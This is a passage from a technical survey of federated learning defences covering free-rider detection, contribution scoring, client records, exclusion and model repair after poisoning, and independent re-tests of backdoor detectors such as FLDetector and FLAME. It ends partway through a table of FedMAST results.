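WEF-defense has each client report how many of its local training steps changed each parameter in one layer by more than the layer's average change. Real training produces a range of counts, but a report calculated from a made-up update typically contains only zeros and the maximum, because there were no training steps. The server adds up each client's reports over all rounds and looks for clients whose totals differ from the rest.

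Nakamura had 30% of clients train honestly for two rounds and then stop. The table gives F1 scores for some of the tests, with the record and without it:

| Data | What the free riders sent | All rounds | Current round only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | Exact copy of the last change | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MNIST, IID | Noisy copy | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | Noisy copy | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, IID | Noisy copy | 0.79 | 0.69 |
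| CIFAR-100, IID | Random numbers | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Two honest rounds were often enough to hide a client's later free riding. Discarding the record did not always help, and on CIFAR-100 with IID data it made detection worse against all four kinds of free rider tested.

Nakamura's own method, S2-WEF, uses the fact that the server also has the global models that a free rider copies. In each round, the server works out the report $\mathcal{F}_g$ that an exact copy would produce and compares it with each client's report $\mathcal{F}_i$:

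$$\gamma_i = \frac{\cos(\mathcal{F}_i, \mathcal{F}_g)}{\|\mathcal{F}_i - \mathcal{F}_g\| + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A high $\gamma_i$ suggests copying. A second score measures how much the client's report differs from the other clients' reports, which helps catch random updates. The server clusters the clients by both scores and flags the more unusual cluster only if at least half its members exceed the threshold for one of the scores.

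In the main tests, one of ten clients stopped training after two rounds. S2-WEF reached an average F1 of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and attack. The other combination averaged 0.86, mainly because an honest client's report happened to resemble a copy's in one of the five runs.

S2-WEF still calculates both scores from the clients' own reports alone. The free riders in these tests forged their reports from made-up parameters, but a client that had trained honestly at first could resend an old, genuine report instead.

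### Checking the work itself

A server can also set clients a task whose result it can check. In each round, *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) has the server send every client the same 100 new labelled examples, called canaries, to train on after their own data. The server then checks whether each client trained on the canaries, using techniques that attackers normally use to find out whether a model was trained on a particular person's data.

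One test measures the error of each client's model on the canaries, which should be lower if the client trained on them. It flags clients whose error is more than one standard deviation from the average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the test flags about 32% of clients even when all are honest. It works better later in training, because early on the improving global model also lowers the error for free riders.

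A second test compares the client's update with the gradients of the canaries and with those of other examples that the server held back. The server flags the client unless the update matches the canaries significantly better or worse than the held-back examples, at the 5% level. This test requires the client to show that it trained, and a client that ignored the canaries should pass only about 5% of the time.

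Passing both tests shows that a client can train, but it doesn't prove that the client used its own data, because a free rider could pass by training on the canaries alone. In the experiments, honest clients trained once on 4,000 examples of their own and three times on the 100 canaries, so the canaries made up about 7% of their training. Recasens and colleagues assume by default that free riders lack the computing power even for that much training.

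Two further tests, which need no canaries, estimate from each update how common each class is in the client's data. The estimates for free riders usually changed less from round to round than those for honest clients, and looked more like a blend of the overall class mix and an even mix. All four tests need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

The most direct check is to repeat the client's training and compare the results. Machines that hold the same data can check each other's work this way. In federated learning, the server lacks the client's data, so the client would have to let an auditor see the data and do the check. If the auditor repeated a random 5% of rounds, a client that faked every round would have a 92% chance of being caught within 50 rounds. The auditor would have to tolerate small differences, since the same calculation can give different results on different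 processors.

Even a perfect check of the computation would show only that the update came from training on some dataset, so a client without useful data could pass by training correctly on unrelated images. Lin and colleagues expect a server with its own validation data to catch this, because the resulting model would perform badly.

### What contribution scores measure

Contribution scores estimate the value of a client's work, whether or not the server can verify that work. A common score, leave-one-out, is the drop in model quality when the server removes the client's update. Another is the Shapley value, the improvement when the client joins, averaged over every order in which the clients could join. A third kind measures how closely the client's update agrees with the combined update.

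In the earlier example, hospitals A and B have equivalent data, and the model reaches 80% accuracy with either of them plus hospital C. Suppose D is a free rider that adds nothing to any group:

| Client | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 30 |
| D, the free rider | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B the same score as the free rider, because A and B can replace each other. The Shapley value separates them from the free rider, but it would also give 0 to an honest client whose data never improve the model.

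This ambiguity arose in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Their free rider ranked between eighth and tenth of ten clients on a version of the Shapley value. The same client had ranked last when it trained honestly, so no one could tell from its low rank whether it had trained.

Both scores need validation data, but *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) tests scores that don't. One of five clients had very little data and duplicated it to match the average amount, which would raise any score based on quantity. Flagging outliers in the scores was enough to screen for this client, but early in training it missed the client more often and sometimes flagged an honest one.

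Scores also depend on how the server combines updates. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) gave five clients increasingly unreliable labels, from entirely correct for the first to entirely random for the last. The scores add up to 1, so an equal share is 0.20. Zeno, one of the rules they tested for combining updates, keeps the updates that most reduce the error on the server's own data.

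| Score | Aggregation rule | Client with correct labels | Client with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the combined update | Plain average | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Agreement with the combined update | Krum | 0.188 | 0.212 |
| Approximate Shapley value | Plain average | 0.203 | 0.189 |
| Approximate Shapley value | Zeno | 0.187 | 0.187 |

Switching the aggregation rule to Krum reversed the ranking by agreement. The Shapley scores hardly distinguished correct labels from random ones under either rule, and most of their changes between rules were not statistically significant. In a separate test, a client that mislabelled its data or reversed its update got the lowest agreement score under every rule tested. A low agreement score can therefore expose a crude attacker.

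### Scores that clients can raise

Scores based on agreement can reward copying. Suppose the correct update has length 1, and each honest update adds an independent deviation of length 2 at right angles to it. An honest update then has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the correct one, compared with 0.98 for the average of 100 such updates. A free rider that resends the previous round's average can therefore outscore every honest client if the correct direction has barely changed since that round.

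Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, showed that a client can deliberately raise its score. They tested this on the lowest-scoring of ten clients with five scoring methods, including some that use validation data. In one test, the client rose to second place. Manipulating the score took between 1/270 and 1/7 of the computation that honest training takes.

The manipulation did little damage to the model. Xu and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 1% or less, but their results include a drop of 1.4 percentage points compared with training without an attack. Accuracy rose in many tests.

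Five defences that look for suspicious updates did worse than random guessing, even though the server knew that exactly one client was malicious. Guessing would identify that client in 10% of rounds. The defences identified it in at most two of the 60 rounds, and in some tests they never did.

Gao and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different attack. A client that ranked last of ten rose to between second and seventh place. The attack changed the model's accuracy by between a 4-point loss and a 7-point gain, so their description of it as preserving accuracy is only roughly right. A filter for unusual updates caught the client in at most 2% of rounds. Clients that already ranked high gained little from the attack.

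Pejo and colleagues made the strong assumption that the attacker could see the server's validation data and the other clients' updates. In one round of a test on income data, the attacker roughly tripled its leave-one-out score and doubled its approximate Shapley value. Because the manipulated update also improved the model, they question whether this should count as malicious. A second attack lowered a chosen competitor's score and worked best when the clients' data differed. But it lowered the attacker's own score even more, and repeating it visibly damaged the model.

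### Reading a low or a high score

A low score is evidence that a client's updates added little by the server's chosen measure. The client may be a free rider, but it may also have poor data, hold the same data as another client, or be the target of a competitor's attack. Concluding that it did not train requires evidence about the training itself, such as an update that closely matches the last change in the global model or a failed canary test.

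A high score is evidence that the updates did well on that measure, and sometimes that they improved the model. It doesn't rule out a backdoor or show that the client trained on its own data, since Xu and colleagues' client earned its high score with almost no training.

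## What should the server record, and what should it do with a suspect?

The server should record a client's attendance separately from the evidence about its honesty, and judge honesty only by updates that arrived. Many suspects are honest, so the server should start with responses it can reverse. Excluding a client stops further harm but leaves past harm in the model, which then needs retraining or repair. Repair requires more stored history than detection does, and that history is a privacy risk.

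### The fields of a client record

| Field | What it holds | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Identity or pseudonym | A name that stays the same between rounds | Whether this is a client the server already knows |
| Last contact | Time of the last heartbeat or message | Whether to keep waiting |
| Stage reached | Invited, downloaded, training or uploading | Whether to look for a network fault or a training fault |
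| Lateness | How late each update was, and whether the server still needed it | How long to set the deadline, and whom to invite |
| Participation count | Invitations, deliveries and tested updates | How far to trust the suspicion score |
| Suspicion score | The current score and the round of its last change | Whether to use the next update, and at what weight |
| Past decisions | Each flag, exclusion and readmission, with the reason | Whether to readmit, and which updates to undo |

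The extra detail under lateness keeps over-selection from counting against clients.

The server can condense attendance into one number. Behfar and Mortier describe a moving average, here with the weight they give as an example:

$$a_t = 0.9\,a_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the client finished on time in round $t$ and 0 if it did not.

*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) rates each client's honesty between 0 and 1. The clients are vehicles that train a model to recognise road conditions from camera images, and the attackers label hazardous roads as safe. Every vehicle starts at 0.80 and gains 0.05 when its update passes the server's test. When an update fails, the vehicle loses 0.15 times its number of failures in a row. The server blacklists any vehicle whose rating reaches 0. Vehicles that the server doesn't select keep their rating.

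### From active to excluded

The server should record each client's availability (active, late or absent) separately from its trust status (trusted, suspect or excluded). Otherwise, a client could stop being marked as suspect by disconnecting for a while.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Active to late | The deadline passes while heartbeats continue |
| Active or late to absent | Heartbeats stop for longer than the timeout |
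| Late or absent to active | The client has the current model and delivers on time |
| Trusted to suspect | An update that arrived fails a test |
| Suspect to trusted | Later updates pass, and the score recovers |
| Suspect to excluded | Updates fail repeatedly, and the score crosses a limit |
| Excluded to readmitted | Someone finds and fixes an innocent cause, and trial updates pass |
| Readmitted to trusted | Updates keep passing at reduced weight |

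Absence alone should not make a client a suspect. By Bayes' rule, an absence multiplies the odds that a client is malicious by

$$\frac{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{honest})}$$

If malicious and honest clients both miss 10% of rounds, the likelihood ratio is 1, so an absence is not evidence that a client is malicious. Attackers who want to influence the model have a reason to participate. If they miss only 2% of rounds, honest clients still miss 10%, and 1% of clients are malicious, an absent client has only a 0.2% chance of being malicious. Absences can still reveal an attack on the network, in which case the absent clients are the victims.

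### One client over six rounds

Consider a hospital that starts with an on-time average of 1 and a rating of 0.80. The server uses both formulas above.

| Round | What happens | On-time average | Rating | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its update arrives on time and passes | 1.00 | 0.85 | Active, trusted |
| 2 | Its update misses the deadline, and the server discards it untested | 0.90 | 0.85 | Late, trusted |
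| 3 | It is silent | 0.81 | 0.85 | Absent, trusted |
| 4 | It returns, and its update fails the test | 0.83 | 0.70 | Active, suspect |
| 5 | Its update fails again | 0.85 | 0.40 | Active, suspect |
| 6 | Its update fails a third time | 0.86 | 0 | Excluded |

The server excluded the hospital while its attendance was improving. If the server had counted the hospital's absences in rounds 2 and 3 as failures, the rating would have reached 0 in round 4, at the first failed test. The absences themselves could have caused that failed test if the test predicts new updates from old ones.

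The rating rule can also miss a vehicle that fails regularly. A vehicle that fails every fourth test gains 0.15 over the three it passes and loses 0.15 on the one it fails, so its rating never falls for long. But an honest vehicle whose updates fail at random more than about 21% of the time tends to drift towards the blacklist. Such failures could be common, because FedTrident's test always divides the round's updates into two groups and treats the denser one as poisoned, even if every vehicle is honest.

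Exclusion also takes time. In the main experiments, the server picked 20 of 100 vehicles in each of 60 rounds, so three failures in a row took about 15 rounds. Any poisoned update that passed the test during those rounds was already in the model.

### Letting a client back in

FedTrident's algorithm never removes a client from its blacklist, and SafeguardSGD and Adaptive Federated Averaging also exclude clients permanently. Permanent exclusion is harsh when most flagged clients may be honest.

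A server could instead run a trial, in which the excluded client trains and sends updates that the server tests but does not add to the model. Passing the trial shows that a fault has gone away, but not that the client is honest, because an attacker can behave well for as long as the trial lasts. The case for readmission is stronger if there is also an explanation, such as faulty scanner software that the hospital has since replaced. The server should keep the earlier exclusion on record so that it can take it into account if the client fails again.

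### Five possible responses

| Response | If the suspect is honest | If the suspect is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the suspicion | Nothing is lost | Only the aggregation rule limits the attack |
| Reduce its weight | Its data count for less | The attack weakens, unless the client enlarges its updates |
| Exclude it | The model loses its data | Future harm stops, but past harm remains |
| Exclude it and restart | The model loses its data, and everyone repeats the training | Past harm from this client disappears |
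| Exclude it and repair the model | The model loses its data, at a lower cost to the others | Most past harm disappears if the repair works |

The first two are easy to reverse, so they suit weak evidence. An exclusion is reversible only if the server allows readmission.

Harm can persist after the attacker has gone. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that an attacker can insert a backdoor within a few rounds and that it can then persist for many more. The server could remove the backdoor by returning to a global model from before the attack, but it usually doesn't know when the attack began. Restarting training, as FLDetector does after removing suspects, avoids that problem, but every remaining client then has to train from scratch.

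### How FedRecover repairs a model

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) replaces most of this repeated training with estimates. During the original training, the server stores every global model and every client's update. Once the detector identifies the malicious clients, the server restarts from the initial model without them. It can't reuse the remaining clients' old updates unchanged, because the clients computed them from the poisoned model. In tests, doing so produced a model little better than random guessing.

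FedRecover corrects each stored update for the difference between the two models:

$$\hat g_i^t = \bar g_i^t + \tilde H_i^t(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

Here $\bar w_t$ is the original global model in round $t$, $\bar g_i^t$ is the gradient that client $i$ sent for it, and $\hat w_t$ is the model being repaired. The matrix $\tilde H_i^t$ estimates how the client's gradient changes as the model changes.

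For example, suppose an honest hospital's gradient is $w - 6$. In the original round, the poisoned model was at $w = 1$, so the hospital sent −5. If the repaired model is at $w = 3$ in the same round and the estimated rate of change is 1, the server calculates −5 + 1 × (3 − 1) = −3, which is what the hospital would have sent for the repaired model.

Cao and colleagues found that using a single matrix for all clients, as FLDetector does, could leave the recovered model with accuracy close to random guessing, so FedRecover estimates a separate matrix for each client.

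Small errors in the estimates can build up, so clients still do some real training. By default, they calculate exact gradients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. The server also requests an exact gradient from a client when any value in the estimate for that client is suspiciously large. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule alone requires 222 exact rounds, so a client can avoid at most 88.9% of the work of retraining.

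In one test, 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor in a digit classifier, and it worked every time. FedRecover reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, and the recovered model misclassified 7% of ordinary digits. Retraining gave the same results, but FedRecover saved clients 88% of the work on average. The saving was smaller when attackers had reduced the model's overall accuracy and the data were strongly non-IID, because more estimates looked abnormal.

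FedRecover also stayed close to retraining when the detector missed up to half the attackers or wrongly flagged up to half the honest clients. The main exception was when the server used plain averaging and the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers. But retraining used the same faulty list of suspects, so this doesn't show that detection errors are harmless. If the list wrongly includes the only hospital that has patients with a rare disease, both methods produce a model trained without those patients' data.

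The theory guarantees that the repaired model approaches the retrained one if the matrices are exact, the detector catches every attacker, the server uses plain averaging, and the error function is smooth and strongly convex. Neural networks generally don't meet the last condition.

### The storage bill

FedRecover's storage grows with the number of clients, rounds and parameters. Cao and colleagues needed at most 200 GB in their experiments. They estimate about 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds of training a small image model. Ten hospitals training a model with 10 million four-byte parameters for 1,000 rounds would need about 400 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk.

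Crab, the method of Jiang and colleagues, stores less. It keeps updates from the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and from 70% of the clients in those rounds, or 42% of all updates. It also restarts from the latest stored model that the malicious clients had barely affected. In tests with 40 rounds, this model came from rounds 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious and from round 2 or 3 when half were, so starting later saved few rounds.

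Crab stores the client updates that point most closely in the direction of the combined update. An honest hospital with unusual patients would often be among the 30% it discards. The repair uses only clients with stored updates, so the repaired model could lose the contribution of that hospital's data even though nobody accused the hospital of anything.

### Repairs that keep less history

FedTrident stores only one vector per client, the sum of the updates the server accepted from that client. After excluding a client, the server divides this sum by the number of clients in a round and subtracts the result from the global model.

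The subtraction is only approximate, because honest clients may already have corrected part of the damage. Suppose nine honest clients each send the update $1 - w$, where $w$ is the model's current value and 1 is its best value. At $w = 0$ they each send 1 and an attacker sends −1, so the average moves the model to 0.8. In the next round the server ignores the attacker, and the honest clients bring the model to 1. If the server then subtracts the attacker's share of the first round's average, −0.1, it moves the model from its best value to 1.1.

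Liu and Papadimitratos tested each part of FedTrident separately. In one test, attackers labelled flooded roads as dry:

| Defence | Flooded roads recognised | Flooded roads mistaken for dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting suspicious updates | 61% | 14% |
| Also excluding repeat offenders | 75% | 4% |
| Also repairing the model | 88% | 2% |

Without any attack, an ordinary model recognised only 72% of flooded roads, so the 88% may reflect overcorrection, although accuracy over all road conditions was almost the same as without an attack. Averaged over nine combinations of task and model, exclusion raised the recognition rate for the attacked class by 11 percentage points, and repair added another 5.

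*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the poisoned model. Its method, FAUN, averages each malicious client's last ten updates and uses a small clean dataset to find a nearby update that would do even more damage. The server is meant to cancel this more damaging update for about ten rounds while honest clients train, and then the honest clients continue training alone. Because the server doesn't know in advance which clients will turn out to be malicious, it has to keep the last ten updates from every client.

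FAUN's formula has the wrong sign as printed. It subtracts the harmful gradient from the model, as the paper's ordinary training step does, so it would repeat the attack instead of cancelling it. The experiments may have used the correct sign.

Zhao and colleagues compared methods on handwritten digits with IID data, after six of 20 clients had planted a backdoor. FedEraser, an older method, reuses updates stored at regular intervals.

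| Method | Backdoor success | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.8% | 97.8% | None |
| Retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 seconds |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 seconds |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 seconds |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 seconds |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 seconds |

FedRecover took longer than retraining here. Jiang and colleagues also found it slower per round, which they attribute to its matrix calculations. It is designed to reduce the work clients do, so it makes more sense for phones connected to a powerful server than for a few well-equipped hospitals. FAUN was fast because it ran 50 rounds instead of 200, though each round took slightly longer than a round of retraining.

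### Many names, one attacker

Exclusion works only if a client can't easily come back under another name. The number of names one attacker can register also matters, because 81 false clients would outnumber 80 honest ones. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

Cao and colleagues note that existing methods for finding false accounts use internet addresses, network behaviour and social connections. These clues can mislead, since honest phones in one office may share an address. FoolsGold instead compares clients' past updates and gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. An attacker can avoid this by making its clients' updates more varied. FoolsGold might also give less weight to two honest hospitals because their data are equivalent.

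In FedTrident, a blacklisted vehicle that registered again would return with the starting rating of 0.80. A lower starting rating would make registering again less useful, but it would also penalise honest newcomers, and almost every phone is a newcomer when phones train only once.

Device attestation makes false identities more expensive. Google's system uses it to check that the phone and the app are genuine, so an attacker can't just simulate a million phones on one computer. But a content farm with 1,000 real phones can pass the check with all of them. If the check reveals only that a phone is genuine, a phone that the server has excluded will pass it again. To recognise that phone, the server would need a lasting identifier, which would end the phone's anonymity.

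As a compromise, FedTrident's vehicles use short-lived pseudonyms issued by a separate authority that knows who they are. The server can link a vehicle's updates within one training run but not between runs. If a vehicle misbehaves, the authority can trace the pseudonym and revoke the vehicle's credentials. Without that step, the blacklist would lose its effect when the next run begins. The arrangement requires everyone to trust the authority.

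Hospitals and banks are easier to identify, because they usually join under a contract.

### The case against long records

Google's 2019 design lets the server record almost nothing about individual clients, because the phones are anonymous and the server doesn't keep their individual updates. Bonawitz and colleagues say that not keeping the updates prevents anyone inside the data centre from attacking a log of them. The method that tells rejected phones when to reconnect also keeps no state. FLDetector, SafeguardSGD and FedRecover could not run on such a system without changes to its privacy design.

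Attendance records alone can reveal private information. A long enough log of when a phone was charging and on Wi-Fi, like those Behfar and Mortier used, shows roughly when its owner sleeps. AW-PSP also shares clients' availability and delay data with other clients, so they could misuse it as well as the server.

Stored updates are more sensitive, since an update can reveal what someone typed. Cao and colleagues argue that storing them adds no risk if an attacker controls the server from the start, because that attacker sees every update anyway. But an attacker who breaks in after training gets updates that would otherwise no longer exist.

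Data-protection law can also limit how long the server keeps these records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a record that uses a pseudonym instead of a name is still personal data if someone can link it to a person. An organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. These rules will often cover a record of a phone or a private car.

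The server can reduce the risk by leaving the history with the clients. In *PDLRecover* (2025), each client uses its own past gradients to calculate its part of the repair, and the clients combine the results without revealing them. This helps only if the honest clients are still available and have kept their histories.

A server can also give each field its own expiry date. It needs a client's time of last contact only for minutes, but it needs the stage the client reached until engineers have dealt with the fault. To detect attackers, FLDetector needs only each client's latest update and recent scores, besides data on the global model. FedRecover needs every update since training began, but a server that is willing to retrain after an attack instead of using FedRecover can delete most of its archive as it goes.

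## How well does detection hold up when others test it?

A detector can do well in one research group's tests and badly in another's, so the error rates in the paper that introduces it are a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere. Most re-tests are by researchers proposing a rival method. Re-tests also tend to include many attackers, and some detectors that do well in that setting wrongly flag a third or more of the clients when nobody is attacking.

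### Old detectors in new papers

Three recent papers each present a new detector and re-test earlier ones for comparison. Dou and colleagues present SafeFL, Abacha and colleagues present FedSurrogate, and *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* presents FedMAST.

The papers measure non-IID data on two scales. Dou and colleagues assign a group of clients to each class and send each image to the group for its class with probability $q$. With ten classes, $q = 0.1$ gives IID data, and higher values make the data more uneven. The other two papers divide the images using a Dirichlet distribution, where lower values of $\alpha$ make the data more uneven.

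Trim is an untargeted attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean. In the scaling attack, clients enlarge a backdoored update. In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on only part of the trigger. The BC-Layers attack concentrates the backdoor in the few layers that matter most to the backdoor.

The table again corrects for the apparent swap of Dou and colleagues' two error-rate columns.

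| Detector | Attack | Dataset | Clients (malicious) | Non-IID data | False positive rate | False negative rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | None | CIFAR-10 | 100 (none) | $q = 0.5$ | 35% | – | Dou and colleagues |
| FLDetector | Trim | CIFAR-10 | 100 (30%) | $q = 0.5$ | 5% | 2% | Dou and colleagues |
| FLDetector | Trim | FEMNIST | 300 (30%) | By writer | 9% | 3% | Dou and colleagues |
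| FLDetector | Scaling and distributed | CIFAR-10 | 100 (30%) | $q = 0.5$ | 30% | 34% | Dou and colleagues |
| FLDetector | Trim and distributed | STL-10 | 100 (30%) | $q = 0.5$ | 0% | 100% | Dou and colleagues |
| FLTrust | Scaling | CIFAR-10 | 100 (30%) | $q = 0.5$ | 18% | 41% | Dou and colleagues |
| FLAME | Distributed | CIFAR-10 | 100 (30%) | $q = 0.5$ | 23% | 7% | Dou and colleagues |
| FLAME | Distributed | CIFAR-10 | 20 (20%) | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 32% | 0.2% | Abacha and colleagues |
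| FLAME | Distributed | CIFAR-10 | 10 of 100 per round (40%) | $\alpha = 0.9$ | 18% | 16% | *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* |
| AlignIns | Distributed | CIFAR-10 | 20 (20%) | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 42% | 65% | Abacha and colleagues |
| AlignIns | Distributed | CIFAR-10 | 10 of 100 per round (40%) | $\alpha = 0.9$ | 54% | 19% | *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* |
| MultiKrum | BC-Layers | CIFAR-10 | 10 of 100 per round (10%) | $\alpha = 0.9$ | 51% | 57% | *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* |

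The re-test of FLDetector on CIFAR-10 used nearly the same set-up as the original tests, in which 28% of clients were malicious. FLDetector classified 96% of clients correctly against the Trim attack, 100% against the scaling attack and 89% against the distributed backdoor attack. The original figures were 93%, 88% and 89% with plain averaging, and 100% for all three with the median. The re-test therefore broadly confirms the weaker original results, those with plain averaging. Against "A little is enough", FLDetector classified only 73% of clients correctly, while a detector that flags nobody would score 70%.

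Mixed attacks, which the original tests didn't include, were harder to detect. When half the malicious clients used the scaling attack and the other half a distributed backdoor, FLDetector's accuracy was 69%, possibly because it splits clients into only two groups. If honest clients have a suspicion score of 1, mild attackers 3 and crude attackers 20, the best split puts the mild attackers with the honest clients.

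All three groups tested FLAME against a distributed backdoor on CIFAR-10. The backdoor worked 2% of the time in Abacha and colleagues' test, 6% in Dou and colleagues' and 90% in FedMAST's. The tests differed in the number of attackers, the network and the data split, so the results cannot show which difference mattered.

A detector's error rates don't predict how much damage an attack does. AlignIns, which looks for updates with unusual directions and signs, missed 65% of malicious clients in Abacha and colleagues' test, yet the backdoor worked only 1% of the time. In FedMAST's test, it missed 19%, and the backdoor worked 90% of the time.

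MultiKrum did worse than random selection in its test. It accepted 57% of malicious updates but only 49% of honest ones.

### Weak baselines

Researchers who propose a new detector benefit when the old ones do badly, and they choose the settings for both. Abacha and colleagues ran a detector called Snowball without its warm-up stage, to fit their limit of 100 rounds. It rejected about 88% of honest clients (all but two of the 16) on every dataset and under every attack. The rate was probably constant because a setting fixed how many clients to keep.

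A comparison can also test a detector on an attack it was not built for. BackdoorIndicator plants a harmless task in the global model and flags clients whose training preserves that task too well. In Dou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it classified every client correctly under the distributed backdoor attack but only 73% under Trim, an attack that plants no backdoor.

FedMAST had an advantage in its main tests because it began with a record of 50 rounds without attacks. For two of the six attacks, the tests compared it only with the trimmed mean, which isn't designed to detect backdoors. The comparison did not include FLDetector or FLTrust.

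Dou and colleagues' figures are accurate, but not all of them support their explanation that very uneven data make it harder for FLDetector to predict updates. Under the Trim attack, FLDetector's accuracy rose from 89% with IID data to 100% at $q = 0.9$. The explanation fits better with a separate test in which each client held only three classes, because accuracy there was lower than in the main test for five of six attacks.

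### Benchmarks without a favourite

Researchers who aren't promoting their own detector have less reason to test against weak attacks. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six common testing mistakes. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, a dataset that is naturally hard to poison, and 40% used simplistic attacks. Khan and colleagues then re-evaluated three defences and found that such mistakes lead to wrong conclusions about robustness.

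Abacha and colleagues found that a detection method can work well on MNIST but much worse on a similar dataset. Against an ordinary backdoor attack on MNIST, FoolsGold missed 0.5% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 8% of honest ones. On Fashion-MNIST, which has images of the same size and the same number of classes, it missed 65% and wrongly flagged 27%.

Shared test suites make such comparisons easier to repeat under the same conditions. *SoK* (2025) provides more than 32 attacks and defences, which researchers can run with three federated learning algorithms and different degrees of non-IID data. It covers both data poisoning and model poisoning, because researchers often test defences against only one. *BackFed* (2025) is a similar suite for backdoor attacks.

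### When nobody attacks

Dou and colleagues also ran the detectors with no malicious clients, so every flag was a mistake:

| Detector | Honest clients flagged, CIFAR-10 | Honest clients flagged, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 43% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 48% |
| FedREDefense | 22% | 7% |
| FreqFed | 19% | 16% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 23% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 5% | 7% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 3% |
| SafeFL, clustering variant | 0% | 0% |

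FLDetector flagged 35% of honest clients on CIFAR-10 when there were no attackers, but only 5% when 30% of clients used the Trim attack. A method that always splits clients into two groups would behave this way, because without attackers both groups contain only honest clients.

FLDetector should avoid this by first testing whether the scores form more than one group. Either that test often gave the wrong answer, or the re-test left it out. FLDetector's original detection tests all included attackers, so they can't show which is true.

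### Attackers that know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows which defence the server uses and shapes its updates to pass. It usually has to compromise, because an update that looks more honest tends to do less damage. FLDetector's designers tested this with an attacker that chooses the update $g$ to minimise

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{attack}}(g) + (1-\lambda)\,\|g - \hat g\|$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the update serves the attack, $\hat g$ is the update FLDetector predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between harm and disguise.

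Suppose the most harmful update would be −10 and the predicted one is 2. If the attacker measures both terms by squared distance, its best choice is $-10\lambda + 2(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$ it sends −10, which is 12 away from the prediction. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it sends 0.8, which is only 1.2 away but no longer pushes the model in the harmful direction.

The experiment adapted the scaling attack on CIFAR-10 in this way. Even when the disguise lowered detection accuracy, the backdoor's success rate stayed low.

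Dou and colleagues obtained a less reassuring result with a different, untargeted attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and sees every client's model. FLDetector missed 20% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 13% of honest ones. Enough attackers evaded detection to reduce the finished model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 65%, from 77% without an attack. With FLTrust, accuracy fell from 81% to 62%. The trimmed mean gave almost no protection, with an accuracy of 14%.

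The two experiments are consistent, because a backdoor can fail under constraints that still allow an untargeted attack to succeed. An adaptive test shows only that one attempt failed, and defenders who design the attack themselves may not try as hard as a real attacker.

### FedMAST

FedMAST tries to make disguise harder by checking many properties of an update at once. It calculates 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction, and the share of the change that falls in the last layer. It then compares each client's value $x$ with the median of the round:

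$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The MAD is the median distance from the median, so a few extreme clients barely affect it. Suppose the last layer accounts for 10%, 11%, 12%, 13% and 30% of five clients' updates. The median is 12% and the MAD is 1 percentage point, so the fifth client's $z$ is about 12, while the others' are between −1.4 and 0.7.

The server combines the features into three tests and flags a client that fails at least two:

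- **Round:** Does the update differ from the others in this round?
- **Squeeze:** Do pairs of related features look unusual together? The score for a pair is $\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$, so two moderately unusual values can add up to a high one.
- **History:** Does the update differ from those the server accepted earlier?

The pairs exist because hiding one feature can expose another. For example, an attacker that keeps its whole update close to the earlier average may have to concentrate its changes in the late layers.

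The server tests separately for slow drift. In each round, it calculates a number $s$ that measures how widely a client's changes spread over different directions within certain layers, compared with the other clients. It then updates the client's running score $D$ to $0.7D + 0.3s$. Positive and negative values of $s$ offset each other, so a client that alternates between 0.6 and −0.6 settles at about 0.1 above or below zero, while one whose $s$ is always 0.6 keeps a score of 0.6. The server can flag a client on this score once the client has taken part five times.

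Finally, the server checks the round as a whole. If the accepted updates are much further from the historical record than the rejected ones, it assumes it accepted the wrong group and chooses again. In a suspicious round, it uses the median instead of the average and adds nothing to the historical record, so attackers can't gradually change what looks normal.

FedMAST's main tests used CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 clients in each of 200 rounds. The last two columns compare it with the defence that came closest to stopping each attack:

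| Attack | Malicious clients per round | False positive rate | False negative rate | Backdoor success, FedMAST | Backdoor success, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
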